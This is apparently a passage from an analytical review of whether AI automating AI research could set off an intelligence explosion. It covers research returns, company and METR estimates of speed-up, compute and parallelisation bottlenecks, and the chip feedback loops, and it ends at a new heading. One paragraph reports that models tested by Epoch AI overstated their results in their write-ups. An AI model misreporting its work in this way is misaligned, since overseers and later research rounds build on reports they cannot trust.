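The example depends heavily on λ as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising if researchers get in one another's way. Davidson had used 0.6 in a 2025 paper. With that value and the same r, λ − β is only about 0.17, and the tenfold speed-up takes roughly three years instead of a year and a half. But the example starts from today's pace, and a company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers would presumably start faster.

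Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, includes such a jump. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks. They then simulated what happens many times, drawing the main inputs at random from these ranges:

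| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means the combined progress from chips and software in a typical recent year. For comparison, GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, came out three years before ChatGPT.

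These percentages look firmer than the guesses behind them. For the middle value of r, Davidson and Houlden began with the 1.4 from image recognition. They doubled it because better software also makes models smarter, and raised it again to about 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the stock of chips would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because they expected returns to get worse by 2030. Each step is reasonable but rough. Without the two increases, the same proportional cuts would bring r to about 0.4, and progress would fizzle out.

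The choice of range for r also strongly affects the result. Davidson and Houlden treat equal ratios as equally likely, so a range from 0.4 to 3.6 makes it about 58 per cent likely that r is above 1 before they simulate anything. A range from 0.3 to 2.7 would make it 45 per cent. For the immediate speed-up, one of their sources was a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Their average answer was about 5 for overall AI progress, but it rose to 14 when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately.

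Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among the limitations and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They conclude more modestly that over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works. That seems a fair use of such a model, although even saying "easily" for the threefold speedup depends on r not being much below 1.

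Their odds also apply only once AI can do all AI research, and don't cover when that will happen. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2025 survey about a similar speed-up. Respondents estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median AI expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave it 8 per cent.

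### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating while people still do much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. One point on this index is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

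In past data, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about one doubling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points therefore has to roughly double research effort, which means each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

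When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the observed gain is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. On this calculation, the loop isn't yet strong enough.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the return is only about 4 per cent per point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research guesses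 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a real fourfold gain would already have come close to doubling the pace of AI progress.

The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all kinds of software progress are counted. If research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. But effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

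The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the return is probably rising, because a slightly better model helps researchers much more when they already delegate half of their work to it than when they can barely use it. So the calculation gives reason to doubt that AI research had reached self-sustaining acceleration by mid-2026, but not to think that it is far away.

### What the companies report

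The companies' own figures on automation have risen steeply. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, compares AI with people at choosing what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time.

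OpenAI's figures look similar. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, the agents were still doing less work than the people. But these figures measure how much work AI does, and a company could double its agents' hours without learning twice as fast.

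Outside researchers have tried to measure the speed of progress. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the ability of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks has grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

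This is probably the best evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up, but it has large gaps. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

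Anthropic's own public estimate was a little lower. In its August report, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

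Progress can also double in speed for other reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. This was around when companies started training models to reason step by step. METR's baseline begins around the same time, so the speed-up at Anthropic comes on top of the earlier one. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably also contributed in late 2025.

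Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

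Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Something may have changed in a few weeks, but the two statements may also be about different things. Cunningham and colleagues note that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping with its own development to AI doing all of it. Under the looser meaning, AI could have helped a lot with recent models without changing the long-run trend. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it was based on an index.

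The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be real, because companies may differ in how and how much they use AI. It could also come from how each index is built. Either way, a twofold speed-up at one company doesn't establish that the loop sustains itself. Good tools can double a company's pace once, after which progress continues at the new rate or slows as ideas get harder to find.

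### Tests of research ability

Tests outside the companies help explain why heavy use of AI hasn't produced a larger speed-up. AI agents do very well when they have a number to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. Agents do much worse at complicated debugging, and Chan and colleagues note that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

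Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave agents the research questions from two good but unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the judges rejected both of the agents' papers. A post about the work, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, names creativity and judgement as current limitations and suggests that more targeted training might overcome them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please.

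Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a more exact measure, a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Overstated results are a serious problem for an automated loop, since the next round of research would build on them.

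Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent such methods. Each test of this kind will be useful only briefly, because researchers publish their best ideas and models then learn them.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a later trial, in November, in which six of the strongest public models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI models but doesn't build leading ones, so the trial is only indirect evidence about research at OpenAI or Anthropic.

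## Inside AI research: which step holds back the others

AI agents can do all of the engineering for a research paper and still not produce a good one. The equation behind the r threshold does not account for this, because it measures research effort in a single unit, so enough mediocre work always adds up to excellent work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd consequence that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them essential. AI can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest.

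### Capability and efficiency

In this model, AI progress feeds back into research through capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the output per unit of computing power (compute) on those tasks. Efficiency therefore determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can run.

Some invented numbers show why a company needs both. Suppose it has 1,000 human researchers, and σ, which here measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a shortage of another, is 0.5. The model then gives these outputs, counted in human researchers:

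| AI researchers | Share of tasks AI can do | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90% | 93,000 |
| 10 million | 90% | 99,000 |
| 1 million | 99% | 926,000 |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 1,001,000 |

When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, ten times as many AI researchers add only about 7 per cent to output, because all 1,000 people are already working on the remaining tenth and can't keep up. At 99 per cent, the people have far less to cover and output is ten times as high. Automating nine tenths of the remaining tasks then adds only another 8 per cent, because output is already close to the most that 1,001,000 workers, human and AI, can produce. Further automation just spreads the same AI researchers over more tasks.

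Let A again be the level of AI technology. Tadepalli assumes that a 1 per cent rise in A raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. With λ and β as before, capability and efficiency each have their own returns to research effort:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the research ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The ceiling is the most research a company could do with unlimited AI labour. If L is the number of human researchers and α is capability, the ceiling is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). It is 100,000 in the first two rows of the table. A higher σ makes the human-only tasks matter less, so each step of automation raises the ceiling further.

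Research output can't exceed this ceiling or the total number of workers, so in the long run it grows only as fast as the slower-growing of the two. The smaller return therefore determines whether AI progress keeps accelerating, and it has to be above 1 however high the other is.

If capability lags, AI labour becomes abundant, but progress slows to the rate at which the remaining human-only tasks are automated. If efficiency lags, AI may be able to do nearly everything, but the number of AIs doing research grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

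### Which of the two is slower?

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. The compute that AI needs for a given task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling the loop needs.

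Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling removes about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

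Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

In 49 per cent of the simulations, both returns were above 1, which produced an explosion. The efficiency return was the smaller of the two in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The main estimates are also on the optimistic side of those ranges. Across the simulations, the median capability return is 2.01 and the median of the smaller return is 0.99.

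Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli pools four estimates, which range from about 9 per cent a year to a factor of 3.2 a year. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The staff figure mostly covers the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. Errors from this kind of mismatch matter because a fall of about 6 per cent in efficiency returns would bring the main estimate down to the threshold.

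Capability returns would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero and the other inputs kept their main values. But that figure relies on the lengths of tasks in a METR test, which may not match how researchers spend their time, because METR's staff chose the tasks. If long projects make up more of the work, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. With Tadepalli's most pessimistic value for this effect and σ at zero, capability returns fall to about 0.54.

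The time horizon is also a narrow measure. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon, which is possible in theory, would only mean that AI did one kind of computer work with perfect reliability. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Since agents have so far done badly at open-ended research, the last human-only tasks may be much harder to automate than the trend in METR's test suggests.

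Tadepalli's result is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that efficiency could hold AI research back than for the claim that capability won't. The model also includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Companies need compute for experiments and training runs too, and a shortage of compute for either could stop the loop even if both returns were above 1.

### Growth spurts

Efficiency itself has parts that AI may improve at very different speeds. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes whose compute costs add up:

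1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose AI improves A₂ while A₁ stays at 1. As A₂ rises from 1 to 10 to 100, A rises only from 0.50 to 0.91 to 0.99. The first tenfold improvement cuts the total resources needed by 45 per cent, but the second cuts them by only 8 per cent, because by then the process that AI hasn't improved uses nearly all of them.

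The loop may be strong enough to speed itself up while A₂ still accounts for a large part of the cost, but then it stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. AI can start another spurt by improving A₁. For example, if A₁ and A₂ both reach 10, A is 5.

A spurt can also end because a process has little room left for improvement. Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, and if a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Kernels are also easy to test, so AI may reach this limit early. Model architectures may have much more room for improvement, but changes to them are harder to test.

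From outside, a growth spurt would look much like the start of an explosion, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is compatible with both. Spurts are also a reason to be careful with Tadepalli's estimates of efficiency returns, which are based on past falls in the cost of running and training models. If those falls came partly from processes that are close to their limits, the same research effort will produce smaller gains in future.

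### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If the stock of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each researcher gets a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

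Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. One would expect this if the two are easy to substitute, since companies would switch to whichever got cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, far above 1.

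But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. If companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, they presumably couldn't use people instead. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-sized experiments, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments, or the reverse, doesn't speed up research.

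The two estimates have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits progress however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then keep accelerating only if β were negative (ideas get easier to find as technology advances), which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Better algorithms don't remove the limit by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs by the same proportion.

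At an elasticity of exactly 1, the result depends on how much of research progress comes from compute. According to a summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute a weight of about two thirds divides effective returns by about three. That would lower their central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and software progress would fizzle out.

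Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much confidence. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the estimate based on frontier-sized experiments, because it implies that the number of those experiments never changed. The estimate based on raw compute is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

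The underlying disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve those extrapolations. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this speeds up progress without changing the conditions for an explosion. To remove the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

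AI could also help researchers waste less compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, mentions better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and stopping unpromising experiments early. Researchers could concentrate on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. These savings could be large, but most look like one-off gains too, since a company can eliminate the same waste only once.

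A limit on compute might not slow progress immediately, though. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that how long a software-driven acceleration lasts depends on how much researchers need experiments, and that nobody had a good estimate of this. AI might therefore improve enormously before a shortage of compute stops the acceleration.

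### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips, a company might not be able to use millions of AI researchers at the same time. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do identical work still produce only one new idea. The usual equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

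The Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses a robot factory to show why this is implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join the factory's staff, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times.

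Trammell argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that divides their work, coordinates it and combines the results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used something like this technology, an AI tool that passed the best ideas from one group of agents to another.

AI research is hard to divide up for two reasons. First, training a model involves calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so faster chips make each experiment finish sooner, but more chips only let researchers run more experiments at once. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems should be good at this in some ways, because new copies of a model can start with everything the others know, without years of training. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. Trammell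 suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins.

The switch from human to AI researchers may therefore bring a large jump in how many can usefully work at once. What happens after that depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing research workforce, the usual threshold for an explosion applies.
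- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

Nobody knows which of these is right. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The experiment would also help test the surprisingly high λ of 1.40 in Chan and colleagues' example. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the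 equations may fail for an enormous workforce.

### How short can a generation get?

Some steps have to happen one after another, so each trip around the loop takes time, called the generation time. Ord proved that AI ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the sum of the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite and ability grows without limit as the trips continue. Each trip adds only a finite amount of ability, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many trips, and these fit into a finite period only if the trips get shorter fast enough.

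Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985). Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and computing speed first doubles after two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

However large the finite gain per trip, ability can become infinite at a finite date only if the trips shrink fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If they take one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, although very slowly. The first 12,367 trips take just over ten years. If the trips shrink slightly faster, even small and shrinking gains can be enough, provided that they add up without limit.

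Each round of AI improving AI almost certainly has a minimum length. If training a leading model always took about three months, as it does now, a company could complete only about four rounds a year. Chan and colleagues' example ignores this limit. In it, software doubles in quality at ever-shorter intervals and becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. Only six three-month training runs fit into that period.

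Growth could still be very fast. Suppose that each three-month trip around the loop adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. If growth were smooth, with A² as the rate of increase per trip, A would reach infinity after three months. If A instead grows in steps, it is 2 after three months, 6 after six, 42 after nine and 1,806 after a year. The growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. Ord thinks that when improvements that speed up the loop arrive in separate steps, growth is normally faster than exponential but has no singularity.

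Companies may find ways to shorten or avoid the three-month training run. They can improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. Redesigning a model's scaffolding can take only seconds. But Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, so they would be another source of growth spurts.

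Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, ability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on ability. Someone who measured progress only during the second phase might wrongly conclude that a singularity was coming. If ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after that, and the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating but ability would never reach infinity.

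Ord adds that none of this makes automated AI research safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stopped increasing, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

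## Chips and chip factories: slower loops that may be harder to exhaust

A company that improves only its software has to run all its experiments and AI researchers on the chips it already owns. AI can raise that limit by helping to make better chips, or more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and also mine and transport the raw materials.

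| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main delay | About 3 months to train a new model | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print the chips | Years to build a new factory |
| Who would control it | Owners of today's AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the US | Also chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Also mining, construction and energy firms, probably including some in China and the Gulf states |
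| Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Room for growth before physical limits | 10¹²-fold | 10⁶-fold | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought describes the odds and limits as very rough. The odds apply only once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out anything people might do to slow the loop down, such as regulation or war.

Forethought expects AI to take over software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Chip engineers mostly work outside the AI companies and often learn through apprenticeship, so data on their work is harder to get. Chip research also involves a wider range of tasks, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, software could go through several rounds of improvement before the first better chips arrived.

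Delays also vary within a loop. Nvidia can often send a new design to the factory straight away, but an improvement by ASML has no effect until a new machine containing it is built and installed. AI can therefore affect chip technology soonest through design, and AI companies have started there.

### AI in chip design so far

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. According to OpenAI, the work took nine months, "accelerated by OpenAI's models". Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratories to test the chip, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. The two figures probably start at different points. Even 16 months is fast, since HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time from concept to tape-out at two to three years.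 Shilov (2026) notes in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the companies disclosed few details, so it is hard to tell how much of the time saved came from AI.

Design is only part of one trip around the loop. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun testing the chip in June and planned to use it for customers' queries later in the year. OpenAI still depends on TSMC to make the chip, according to Fortune (2026). Design work began in the middle of 2024, so going from first designs to first use takes about two and a half years. Even if an AI designed the chip instantly, manufacturing, testing and installation would still take about a year.

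AI agents have also produced a processor design with much less human help. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the processor did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core. People chose the 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune their designs, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). On the other 15, the processor did 3.83 times as much work per watt, so most of the gain carried over to programs the agents had not tuned for. But all these tests came before anyone had manufactured the chip, and a simple core is easy to beat.

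More companies may soon be able to try this. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has announced seven specialised agents, which it plans to make generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Synopsys and OpenAI are also building a model that will operate design tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

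### The fastest loop is the least certain

The software loop has the shortest delays, but Forethought gives it the lowest chance of continued acceleration because estimates of r, the returns to research effort, cluster around the threshold of 1 for software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) argues that r is comfortably higher for chips.

Historically, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. Forethought cuts this figure, r, to 3, assuming that human mental work makes up 60 per cent of those inputs. It then raises r to about 6 because better chips also make it possible to train smarter models, and lowers it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. These adjustments are as rough as the ones Davidson and Houlden made for software, but they leave more margin for error. If better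 chips didn't make models any smarter, r would still be about 2, whereas the same change lowered the software estimate to about 0.4.

The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, r rises above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

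Forethought also offers a historical parallel. The human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and successive doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and come up with better ways to farm it. Doubling times have since stopped shrinking because people in richer countries have had fewer children. The owners of robot factories would presumably keep expanding as long as it was profitable, so their growth may not slow for the same reason.

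A slow loop with good returns can overtake a fast one surprisingly early. Suppose software first doubles in four months and has an r of 0.7, so that each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. Chip technology takes two years to double but has an r of 2, so each doubling takes about 30 per cent less time than the last. After three years, software has doubled four times and chip technology once. But chip technology completes its seventh doubling after 6.2 years and software only after 6.7. (This ignores any minimum time for printing chips, which would delay the crossover.)

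The loops can also work together. Forethought adds up their values of r, so two loops with an r of 0.6 each would accelerate jointly, though neither would alone. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. Both figures would be higher if the loops' odds were independent, since the chance that at least one loop was strong enough by itself would already be about 83 per cent for the first two and 97 per cent for all three. Forethought thinks the loops are likely to succeed or fail together, because all of them are weak if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research.

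Chip technology is less likely than software to be stalled by ideas getting harder to find, but it may reach its ceiling sooner. Forethought thinks chips can improve only about a hundredfold within today's approach to making them, which is fewer than seven doublings. If each doubling of research effort doubles chip performance five times, effort has to double only about 1.3 times to reach that limit. Even the millionfold gain in the table, which would take chips close to a physical limit on energy efficiency, needs only four doublings of effort. Chip production has more room to grow if it can expand into space, since capturing all of the sun's energy would allow a further billionfold expansion.

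Forethought considers three scenarios fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology can't sustain acceleration even together. Progress speeds up only once robots are building chip factories, and it starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024.
- In the bumpy scenario, software races ahead and then slows after improving about a thousandfold. Chips and factories take over later, slowly at first.
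- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips and building factories, so those loops are already fast when software slows down.

In the first two scenarios, AI that is far better than people arrives only after long delays and a lot of construction. Forethought thinks too few people have planned for this possibility. The scenarios also differ in who holds power. A single company could pull far ahead if better software were enough, but if it needed better chips, it would depend on suppliers in several countries, as OpenAI already depends on TSMC.

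### How output pays for more AI

More chips also cost money, which adds an economic feedback loop. More capable AI produces more output, some of that output pays for chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" can mean a country's production or one AI company's revenue. A company needs only enough revenue to buy more chips, so the loop can operate within it without visibly affecting the wider economy. The researchers think this is already happening, although AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment.

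This loop can run without AI doing any research. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5 per cent, and the company spends 1 per cent more on training chips for every 1 per cent of extra revenue. If 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent, the original gain leads to a further gain of 0.25 per cent, which is too small for this loop to accelerate progress on its own. But gains from different loops add together, so if the research loop contributes 0.8 per cent, the total is 1.05 per cent, more than the original 1 per cent, and progress accelerates.

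Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because larger economic loops are slower. Leaving it out is reasonable for a forecast of the next year or two, but could miss a large part of the growth over a longer period. They cite an estimate that the total supply of chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency they assume, and people still do nearly all the work of building chip factories.

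### Research sectors that help one another

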